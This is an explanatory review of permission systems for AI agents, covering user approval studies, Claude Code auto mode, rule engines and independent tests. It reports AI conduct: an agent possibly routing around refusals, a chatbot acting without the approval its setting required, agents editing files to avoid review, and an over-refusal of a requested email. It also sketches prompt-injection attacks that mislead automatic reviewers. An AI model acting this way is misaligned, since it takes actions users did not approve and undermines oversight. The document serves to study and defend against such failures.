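Designers who think short grants are safer may want to make every grant short. Apple tried this with screen recording in macOS Sequoia, using a weekly prompt. In early test versions, the prompt also returned whenever the user restarted the Mac or logged back in.

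TidBITS's *macOS 15 Sequoia's Excessive Permissions Prompts Will Hurt Security* (2024) describes how a writer who takes many screenshots had to confirm the permission every day or two. He didn't mind doing so once after a major system upgrade, since that is when people discover old apps they no longer use. But the same prompt kept returning. The "Open System Settings" button seemed to offer more information, but clicking it had the same effect as clicking "Continue To Allow" and gave no explanation. The writer argued that prompts like these reduce security because people pay less attention to them.

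Apple partly relented in a later beta, which offered "Allow For One Month" and no longer prompted users after restarts, according to TechRadar's *On macOS Sequoia you’ll only have to deal with screen recording permission*. Someone with five screen recording apps would get 60 prompts a year, down from at least 260. TechRadar still wanted a way to approve an app permanently.

The Sequoia prompts came at fixed intervals, whether or not anything had changed, so the user usually had no reason to answer differently. A prompt makes more sense after a change that affects the risk, such as a new owner for the app, a new recipient for a message or a new kind of file in an approved folder.

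Agents make the problem worse because they need access so often. Michael and Roesner found that four of the five commercial agents they tried in May and June 2026 relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to give approval in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a remote browser, they couldn't set any permissions for that browser. A person tired of the prompts in chat mode could therefore switch to agent mode, which had none. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research showing that people overwhelmed by prompts often grant too much.

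The macOS 27.3 beta drew similar complaints. Tsai quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who said people had asked Apple for fewer alerts so that agents could work without constant supervision, and had received scarier ones. Steinberger also said he had a Mac with no data to protect, but still couldn't leave it unattended to build iPhone apps. A broad, persistent grant seems reasonable on a machine like that, because the user has already limited the risk by keeping everything valuable off it, but it would be a bad idea on the computer where the same person reads email. *macOS 27.3* reports that others looked for ways around the new prompts, and the hidden flags in beta 2 let them disable both the warnings and the app-by-app limits.

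The options in a permission prompt can also lead people to grant permanent access. Claude's browser pane has no option that fits a user who wants help on one site for an afternoon. "Allow once" may mean answering the same question many times, and "Always allow" lasts until the user revokes it. Claude's prompt for desktop apps avoids this problem by offering a session grant and no permanent one. The user has to approve the app again in each new session, but can't grant permanent access just to stop the prompts.

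## How people answer permission requests

A permission prompt protects users only if they can tell a bad request from a good one, and research on phones gives little reason to expect that they can. Yan cites Felt and colleagues (2012), who found that people overlooked or misunderstood Android permissions. Yan also cites a field study by Wijesekera and colleagues (2015), which found that people's willingness to allow access depended on the context. A coding agent may ask for permission hundreds of times in a session, whereas a phone app asks for only a handful of things.

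### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Approval rates alone are not enough to tell whether users read the requests. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a user who judged every request correctly would approve 99.9% of them, while a user who never looked would approve 100%. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became more tired or that Claude became better at choosing commands.

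The rate also leaves out people who have stopped answering. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't approve everything put in front of them. A plan is probably easier to judge than a shell command, and users are more likely to have an opinion about it. However, rejecting a plan often just means wanting the work done differently, so we can't infer from the gap how many of the approved commands were harmful.

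Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission requests through a research vendor, which gave coding tasks to 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, while 110 got past both the reviewer and the tester.

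The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main explanation, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Halving the number of prompts would not have fixed that high early approval rate.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. Anthropic doesn't report whether it assigned the number of earlier prompts at random, and testers who rush may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was making automatic review the default. Still, 13.6% is so low that real users could catch dangerous commands three times as often and still miss most of them.

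### A simulated day with three permission designs

Shell commands are hard to read, so people might answer permission requests better when the requests are in plain language and concern ordinary life. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, covering a morning inbox, a trip to the airport and evening planning. The user's stated goals required 11 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

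Yan compared three ways of deciding what the assistant could do. One group approved or denied every action. In the automatic-review group, a model had judged each action beforehand and either let it run or passed it to the participant. The rules group first set a standing rule (allow automatically, ask first, or never allow) for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories, such as searching the inbox, ran without a prompt.

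| | Approving every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that wrote its own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action and 14.5 points less than the automatic-review group. Only the 20.1-point difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time, because setting them up also took time. Participants in all three groups allowed nearly all the required actions.

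The 14.5-point difference is weak evidence of how well a model blocks overreach, because the reviewing model never refused an action itself. It let eight required actions run and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that were overreach. People therefore made most of the important decisions in all three groups.

The rules group made so many decisions at the prompt because 114 of its 140 rules were "ask". Another 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Even for private information, 23 chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". A "never" rule for private information would not have blocked any required action in this scripted day, but participants couldn't have known that when they set the rule.

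Across the 35 participants there were 245 attempts at overreach. The rules blocked 31 automatically, let 15 run and sent 199 to the participants, who approved 133. Participants therefore explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

### Why the rules group approved more

The rules added little protection because people chose "ask" so often. A separate difference, in how the groups answered the same requests, explains why the rules group did worse than people who had no rules and also had to decide on all seven actions.

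| Overreach action | Approving every action | Automatic review | Standing rules, when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
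| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group without rules approved 40% of the overreach requests it saw. If the rules group had done the same, it would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, almost the same share as the group without rules. The whole gap therefore comes from the rules group approving a larger share of the overreach requests it saw.

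Selection explains part of this. People who chose "never" for private information didn't get prompts about it, so those who did get them were probably more relaxed about privacy to begin with. But selection can't explain all of it. Of the 35 participants, 31 got a prompt about the lounge pass and 19 approved it. Even if the other four would all have refused, that is 54% of the group, compared with 32% of those who approved every action.

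Participants in the rules group don't seem to have hurried either. They spent about nine seconds on each prompt, versus about eight in the group that approved everything, although that group's average includes trivial requests such as the inbox search. People who have just written rules may assume that any request that reaches them has already passed some kind of check, or they may feel they have already done the careful part. Yan's data can't distinguish between these explanations, and participants reported feeling in control under all three designs.

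Participants also approved things they had ruled out a few minutes earlier. Before the simulated day, Yan asked whether an assistant should do various things on its own. In 56 cases, a participant in the rules group had answered "never", later set the rule to "ask", and then got a prompt about that same action. They approved the action in 24 of these cases, and 17 of the 35 participants did so at least once.

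The wording may be partly responsible. The earlier question described private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch", while the prompt described the action only as "Read your private messages", so participants had to remember for themselves that the task didn't require this. Some may also have reconsidered for good reasons, since agreeing to one request is different from letting an assistant act alone.

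The study involved no real money or messages, and the session took about 11 minutes, so it can't show how people behave after a month with an agent. It also provides little evidence about approval fatigue. The group with the most prompts refused the most overreach, the opposite of what we would expect from fatigue, but 18 prompts are too few to cause it.

Some approvals of overreach were reasonable, since Yan's label means only that the task didn't require the action. Almost everyone allowed the call to the airport, for example, and many travellers would be happy for an assistant to make it. The four categories were also broad, so a participant who wanted to allow the airport ride but not the lounge pass had no rule for that except "ask".

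Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment ended. Among the 94 participants who were randomly assigned, the gaps were somewhat larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, so the extra recruitment doesn't explain the result.

Yan concludes that "ask", the middle option, is less cautious than it appears because it only postpones the decision to a moment when people often approve. Yan suggests that before users choose "ask", the software could show them examples of actions that would trigger a prompt. For actions that can be undone, a short countdown could replace the prompt, with the action going ahead unless the user cancels it.

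### How people decide what data to share

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* focuses on requests for personal data. It asked 205 people to each train an imaginary assistant by answering 20 questions about sharing data with various tools. They could choose to share always, share this once, refuse this once, or never share.

Participants chose "always share" for 33.8% of the data overall, but the rate ranged from 55.6% for entertainment to 22.2% for finance. It was 48.9% for health and fitness, 41.6% for smart-home devices, 36.0% for travel, and between 30% and 33% for shopping, work and social life.

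Answers also varied within a subject. In travel, people chose "always share" for 43.9% of requests involving a calendar but only 17.8% of those involving a cloud drive, where the assistant would fetch passport scans and visa records. A single rule for "travel" would suit few people, much as one rule for "spending money" was too crude in Yan's study.

Five of the 20 questions included data that the task didn't need. This made participants somewhat more cautious. The share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to about 79%, and the share who chose "always share" at least once fell from about 83% to 74%.

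Whether participants refused to share unneeded data depended largely on whether they noticed it was unneeded. They first picked out the data they thought each task required. They shared unneeded items about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought the items were necessary, and still shared them about 38% of the time when they correctly saw that they were not. They did so even though every question warned that the assistant might collect too much, and the researchers had asked about privacy at the start to make people more careful.

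The researchers then built a model to predict the answers, so that an agent wouldn't have to ask so often. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the roughly 26% of requests where its confidence was highest.

The researchers used only the "always" and "never" answers, and 69% of those were "always", so a program that shared everything would have been right 69% of the time. With no record of a user's earlier decisions, the model scored 66.9%, slightly worse. With answers to between one and four earlier queries, it reached 77.7%, so nearly all its value comes from knowing the individual user. At its best, it would still have shared about 15% of the data that people had said never to share.

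Leaving out the "this once" answers also removed the cases where people were least sure, which are presumably the hardest to predict. A model that predicts answers accurately will reproduce people's oversharing along with their real preferences.

### What software practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn against treating past approvals as preferences at all. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Some interviewees approved requests because they had a deadline, so an agent that learned from those approvals would learn about their time pressure rather than what they wanted to allow. One said they had three hours to deliver something and did not intend to read anything. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the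 purpose of using an agent to save time.

In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People are probably less careful than they reported. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study in which 12 people could explain how their oversight of AI had slipped but did not always notice it while it was happening. The survey answers are also hard to reconcile with the 86% of dangerous commands that testers approved, although the testers were a different group and the survey relied on volunteers.

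Practitioners know which requests deserve attention. About 77% check more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do the same when a request is unexpected. Most would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator rights (56.1%).

Nearly all respondents (98.1%) are more willing to grant read-only access. This preference makes sense for avoiding damage, but it is hard to reconcile with their refusal to share sensitive data. A project folder may well contain passwords or customer records, which an agent with read-only access to the folder could read.

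Refusing a request may not stop an agent from trying to do the same thing another way. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, an agent told "don't read this password file" could still look for the password elsewhere, but "don't do anything that needs my password" would rule that out too.

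Someone who approves requests without reading them may still be supervising the agent in other ways. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% interrupted or redirected an agent when necessary, and 52.3% checked its output at the end. This is another reason a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have given up control. Checking afterward works for code that can be restored from an earlier version, but it doesn't help with an email the agent has already sent.

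### Approvals in reports of damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when these habits go wrong. They collected 290 public reports, mostly GitHub issues, of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of the 290 reports, 158 described actual harm, such as a wiped drive or a deleted home folder, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses.

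Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, typically because the user had turned on what developers call "YOLO mode", which lets everything run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. Some reports involved both problems.

A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code, and a person who approves the command approves all of it. Other requests contain a long line of shell code that few people could interpret at a glance. Reading carefully would not help with the first kind of request and would help only slightly with the second.

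These 290 reports can't be used to estimate how often approvals lead to damage, because people post about disasters, not about the prompts that prevented them, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. The software around the model contributed to the incidents in 218 reports and the model itself in 168, so in many cases the user was only one of several weak points. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts push people to approve everything.

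### What happens when the prompt says more

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested with 80 volunteers whether more informative permission prompts help. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent asks permission to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request itself looks wrong, because the tool and the recipient are both allowed.

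Each volunteer used one of four prompt designs and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The second and third designs each added something to the one before, and the fourth arranged the same facts as the third differently.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
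| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last design showed the user that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't label this a violation, so the user still had to compare it with the original instructions, which appeared on the same screen.

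Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence seems to have helped further, but with only 20 people per design, the difference between the two designs that supplied the facts could be due to chance. Both did equally badly on violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests under each design.

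Better prompts take longer to read. The consequence statement added about 17 seconds per decision compared with the short description, or about 28 minutes over 100 prompts. People would probably stop reading the prompts long before the hundredth. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so volunteers also had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees an unsafe request once a month. Consequence statements are best kept for a few consequential actions.

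The statement also has to be correct. It comes from software that tracks how each file was made, so if that software misses a step, the prompt will be clear but wrong. Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people would catch such an error.

People may not notice when an agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised, for instance through a note hidden in a job applicant's résumé. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong, and technical experts were sometimes easier to deceive than other people. Security warnings often made participants trust the agent more, apparently because they took a warning as a sign of openness. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and were easy to check, unlike a permanent notice that "AI can make mistakes".

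Another option is to ask users about larger pieces of work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) discusses batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows the user all the changes together. A batch is more like a plan, which Claude Code users reject 39% of the time, than a single command, which they readily approve. Batch review suits file edits, provided the software keeps the originals until the user accepts the changes.

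## Reusable approvals, written rules and automatic review

With batch review, the user answers fewer prompts but still has to look at every batch. Software can prompt the user less often by reusing an earlier approval, following rules written in advance, or having a model decide. All three methods can limit the agent's access, but they fail in different ways.

| Method | Who decides on each action | What the user sees | Typical mistake |
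|---|---|---|---|
| Reused approval | A program, using the user's earlier answers | A prompt when an action goes beyond those answers | Misjudging what kind of action it is |
| Written rules | A program, using rules from the user or an administrator | A prompt when the rules don't settle the matter | Matching the text of a command but missing its effect |
| Automatic review | A model | Usually nothing, unless the model blocks something | Treating a vague request as permission |

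### Reusing an approval within limits

Clicking "Always allow" for a connector's tool usually permits anything the agent does with that tool. If a user always allows file search so that an agent can find prices in a sales folder, the agent can also search the rest of the computer. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its connectors and sets definite limits on each approval.

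For every tool call, ConLeash first has a model write a short description with four parts: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does (read, write, delete or run something). A program that uses no AI then compares the description with the user's earlier approvals. In the paper's notation, an approval φ′ covers a new call φ when

φ ⊑ φ′ ⇔ (*lᵢ* ⊑ *lᵢ*′) and (*lₒ* ⊑ *lₒ*′) and (*τ* ⊑ *τ*′) and (*E* ⊑ *E*′).

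The symbols stand for the source (*lᵢ*), destination (*lₒ*), sensitivity (*τ*) and effects (*E*), and ⊑ means "is no broader than". A file is no broader than the folder that contains it, and reading is no broader than reading and writing. The approval doesn't cover a call if any of the call's four parts is broader than the approval allows.

Suppose an agent wants to read `/project/src/lib/utils.py`. ConLeash can offer approval for that file, for everything in the `lib` folder, or for everything under `src`. If the user widens the approval to `lib`, the agent can read the other ordinary files there without a prompt. It still has to ask before it deletes one of them, opens anything in `/project/secrets`, or reads a password file in `lib`. Approval for an email address could widen in the same way, from one colleague to everyone at the company. ConLeash also ties the recipient to the files the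 agent may attach, so approval to send someone a brochure doesn't cover sending them the payroll.

ConLeash saves the user's choice as a rule. If several rules cover a later call, ConLeash follows the most specific one. If the most specific rules conflict, or if no rule applies, it asks the user.

Users can also set limits that no later approval can override, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". A model translates the sentence into a rule, and a separate model call writes test cases to check the translation. ConLeash also tracks sensitive data as it moves, so if an agent compresses a private file and tries to email the archive, the rule still blocks the email.

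### How well ConLeash worked

The researchers tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls for 13 real connector servers, including Slack and Gmail. It made the right decision at 98.2% of the 3,538 steps. It flagged all 1,440 calls that went beyond an earlier approval and blocked 341 of the 356 that broke one of the user's fixed limits. Most of the misses involved limits that ConLeash had no way to express. For example, it couldn't enforce a ban on inviting outsiders to calendar events, because it couldn't distinguish outsiders from colleagues.

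A model wrote the test sequences, and the researchers worked out the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure. The results therefore show that ConLeash applies its rules consistently, but not that the rules match what users want.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. They judged that 291 calls went beyond what the user had approved, and ConLeash caught 278 of those. That would mean at least five or six prompts in an average session of 29 calls.

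Checking the rules takes 8.2 milliseconds, but the model takes 4.69 seconds to describe each call. An agent that makes 100 calls would wait almost eight minutes for descriptions, unless ConLeash could reuse ones it had prepared earlier.

Sixteen people then tried ConLeash for about an hour each. Beforehand, 13 said they used "Always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and three said they read prompts carefully. They worked through six tasks with recorded agent actions, using ConLeash for some and ordinary allow and deny buttons for the others. They chose "Always allow" for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons, and 41.9% of tool calls with ConLeash ran because of an earlier approval. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

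More "Always allow" clicks are less worrying with ConLeash than they would normally be, because each approval had limits and the agent had to ask again when it reached one. However, these figures only show which buttons people chose, not whether they refused the requests that went too far. A researcher also watched each session over a video call, so participants were probably more careful than usual.

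In three further tasks, participants wrote fixed limits in their own words for a live agent. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 limits. It failed when the wording was too vague, as in "don't touch my photos", though many people would naturally phrase a limit that way.

ConLeash can't yet express a time limit such as "allow for today". It makes a persistent grant narrower but doesn't make it end sooner.

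### Allow, ask and deny rules

ConLeash builds up rules as the user answers prompts. Many agents also let people write rules beforehand. In Claude Code, a rule names a tool and, optionally, a pattern, such as one file or every command that begins with `curl`, a program for making web requests. When a call matches, an allow rule lets it run, an ask rule always prompts the user, and a deny rule refuses it.

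*When Answering Is Administering* (2026) explains how Claude Code resolves conflicts between permission rules. It checks deny rules first, so a deny rule overrides any allow rule that matches the same call. If no rule allows a call, Claude asks the user. Claude Code combines the rules from the administrator, the user, the project and the current session, so employees can't override a company's deny rule by adding their own allow rule.

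This is safer than letting the most specific rule take precedence, but it makes exceptions difficult. A company that denies all `curl` commands can't allow `curl` for its own website. It would have to replace the general ban with a list of narrower ones and would probably miss something.

Answering a prompt can also change the rules. Some developers use software that forwards Claude Code's prompts to a phone or a chat. The software's reply can add or remove rules or switch the permission mode, and it can save the change in a settings file for later sessions. A user could see only a yes-or-no question and not know that the reply also changed the permission settings.

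### When the command looks harmless

Rules for shell commands usually match the text of the command, so they can miss hidden effects just as people do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine way to delete old build files and compile a program again. A project file called the Makefile determines what the command deletes, so a rule that allows the command would let it remove only the build folder in one project, but the source code and the project's history in another.

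Deny rules have the same weakness. A rule against `curl` won't stop a Python script from contacting the same website.

Many users don't write precise rules. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that allowed shell commands as of June 2026. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

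Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that checks a command's effects instead of its text. Caper runs the command in an isolated container with no internet access and records which files changed, whether the command read any secrets and whether it tried to connect to anything. A model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

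The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that would destroy a file. Each task had a safe version with the same command. The file was destroyed in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems, including a rule checker and Claude Code's auto mode. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the safe versions. Auto mode used an OpenAI model as its reviewer in these runs, so its results might differ with Anthropic's usual reviewer.

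Caper is useful for work on local files, where it can try out actions and undo all of them, but it can't do this with a payment or an email.

### Manual, automatic and skip modes

Instead of writing rules, a user can have a model review the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three permission modes for Claude's browser extension.

In manual mode, the newer version of the side panel prompts the user before each action. The user can allow the action once, allow everything on that website, or deny the action. The older version shows a plan that lists the websites Claude will visit and how it will do the task. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works on those sites without asking about every step.

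In automatic mode, Claude keeps working while a safety check reviews each action. If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. If blocks continue, Claude goes back to asking about every step. Automatic mode is the default in the newer side panel.

In skip mode, Claude doesn't stop to ask and nothing reviews its actions.

Some limits apply in all three modes. For example, Claude can't make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete messages. It also needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information or authorize another app. This requirement seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that Claude never pauses in skip mode.

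Claude Code has equivalent modes, called Manual, Auto and bypass permissions. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new terminal sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. A project's settings files can't turn on auto mode or bypass permissions, because developers often download projects from strangers, who could otherwise include a setting that removed the prompts. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automatic review would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on individual and team plans.

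### How the reviewing model decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Actions that match the user's narrow allow rules also skip review, but auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, until the user switches to another mode. The reviewer checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, connector calls and changes outside the project.

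The automatic review has two stages. First, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning toward blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews that action again with step-by-step reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage reduced the share of actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. Hiding the explanations stops the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve something. Hiding web pages and files keeps any attackers' instructions in them from reaching the reviewer, and a separate check scans that material before the agent sees it. But the reviewer also lacks some useful facts. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that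 ID or made it up.

The user sees nothing when the reviewer approves an action. Manual prompts return after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic has published error rates from several of its own tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test, which used a set of deliberately ambiguous tasks called AmPermBench and produced much worse results.

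| What the reviewer had to judge | Unsafe actions it missed | Harmless actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude went too far | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| 1,053 dangerous commands, also shown to human testers | 11% | Not measured |
| AmPermBench, all 253 actions | 81.0% | Not given |
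| AmPermBench, the 160 actions that reached the reviewer | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history.

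AmPermBench focuses on this weakness. In each of its 128 tasks, the user's goal is clear, but it isn't clear which items the agent may change or how much risk is acceptable. More than a third of the agents' actions never reached the reviewer because they were edits to files inside the project. For example, when agents couldn't find the usual command for a cleanup job, they edited the underlying files directly, and 92.9% of the unsafe actions in those tasks weren't blocked.

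The 81% figure shows that the reviewer performs poorly when the user hasn't said exactly what the agent may touch. It isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in normal use, because most everyday requests are less ambiguous than these. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since improved the reviewer. In one exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic reduced the share of artificial attacks that got through from 12% to 7%.

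In the replay of 50 developer sessions, auto mode likewise stopped six of the 291 calls that went beyond what users had approved. In one session, an agent had permission to work on one project, and auto mode let it delete a folder in another. Li and colleagues don't consider this a defect, because auto mode judges whether an action is dangerous in itself and doesn't keep track of what the user has approved.

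### Access that a task didn't need

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unnecessary access different systems would allow, even if the agent never used it. In one of its 97 tasks, an agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent payment to 1,200. The researchers checked whether each system would also let the agent do things the task didn't require, such as looking at the account balance or redirecting another payment to an attacker. Their score gives more weight to actions that could do more harm.

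By this measure, auto mode allowed 30% of the unnecessary access, compared with 8% to 13% for four research systems. A list of the tools each task needed, with no limits on how the agent used them, would have allowed 36%. Auto mode's figure rises to 54% if every action counts equally, so many of the actions it let through were minor.

Auto mode only slightly reduced the share of tasks completed, from 92.4% to 89.0%. AC4A was stricter but reduced completion by at least 35 percentage points. Progent, in which a model writes rules for each task and updates them along the way, was also stricter, and it didn't reduce completion when it used the better of two models. So a system doesn't seem to need to be as loose as auto mode to complete as many tasks, at least among those tested here.

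Sharma and colleagues also found that auto mode's decision changed on 4% to 5% of calls when they repeated the test. When the user's message contained the instruction to make a call, auto mode allowed every call they tried. That is reasonable if the user intends the instruction, but someone who pastes a stranger's email into the chat may be giving permission without realizing it.

### Misleading the reviewer

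Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection for Anthropic, running 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that automatic review helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with permission checks turned off. Review made a clearer difference for OpenAI's Codex, where the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with automatic review.

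A month later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that did work against Claude Code in auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attack succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs, and argues that developers should rely on operating-system isolation and limits on outgoing network traffic for security.

Willison suggests another attack that the reviewer might miss. An attacker could add a step to a software package's instructions for fetching some model files before running the tests, using a tool that has an ordinary name but steals data. The reviewer would see a normal setup step, so the problem is the same as with `make clean`, except that here the harm is deliberate.

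### Twenty-one proposals and five commercial agents

Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems by how people set permissions, how the software turns those choices into a policy, and how it enforces the policy. They identified three goals that researchers share. Twelve of the proposals reduced the work for users, 11 had formally defined rules, and 12 enforced their rules without relying on a model's judgment, but none fully achieved all three goals.

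To reduce the work, six proposals let users write permissions in ordinary language, and five others use software to predict them from the request or other context. ConLeash seems close to combining all three aims, but it depends on a model to describe each call correctly.

The five commercial agents tended either to prompt the user many times or to let a model decide with little explanation. The clearest example of a model deciding was the Claude chatbot, where users can set a tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, its stated reason was that it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to prevent this except by blocking the tool.

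Codex was more open about its automatic review, which was a visible setting and off by default, although turning it on applied it to every tool in the session. ChatGPT appeared to use a model only to add restrictions. It refused to send an email that imitated a prompt injection, even though the researchers had asked it to.

Some of these details have probably changed since Michael and Roesner's tests, but their criticism of the Claude chatbot still matters because a user who selects "Needs approval" expects to be asked. A hidden reviewer also makes it harder to tell afterward whether a person or a model approved an action.

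### Whether to let a model decide

The best argument for automatic review is that people do the same job badly. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer blocked 800 dangerous commands that the human testers approved, while the testers caught only six that the reviewer missed. The reviewer also did equally well late in a session, when the testers did worst.

Anthropic found a similar difference in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval, so automatic review may not account for the whole difference.

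These comparisons are with people who mostly click "approve". Anthropic said in March that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant prompts. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands got through, and he wants more independent tests. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

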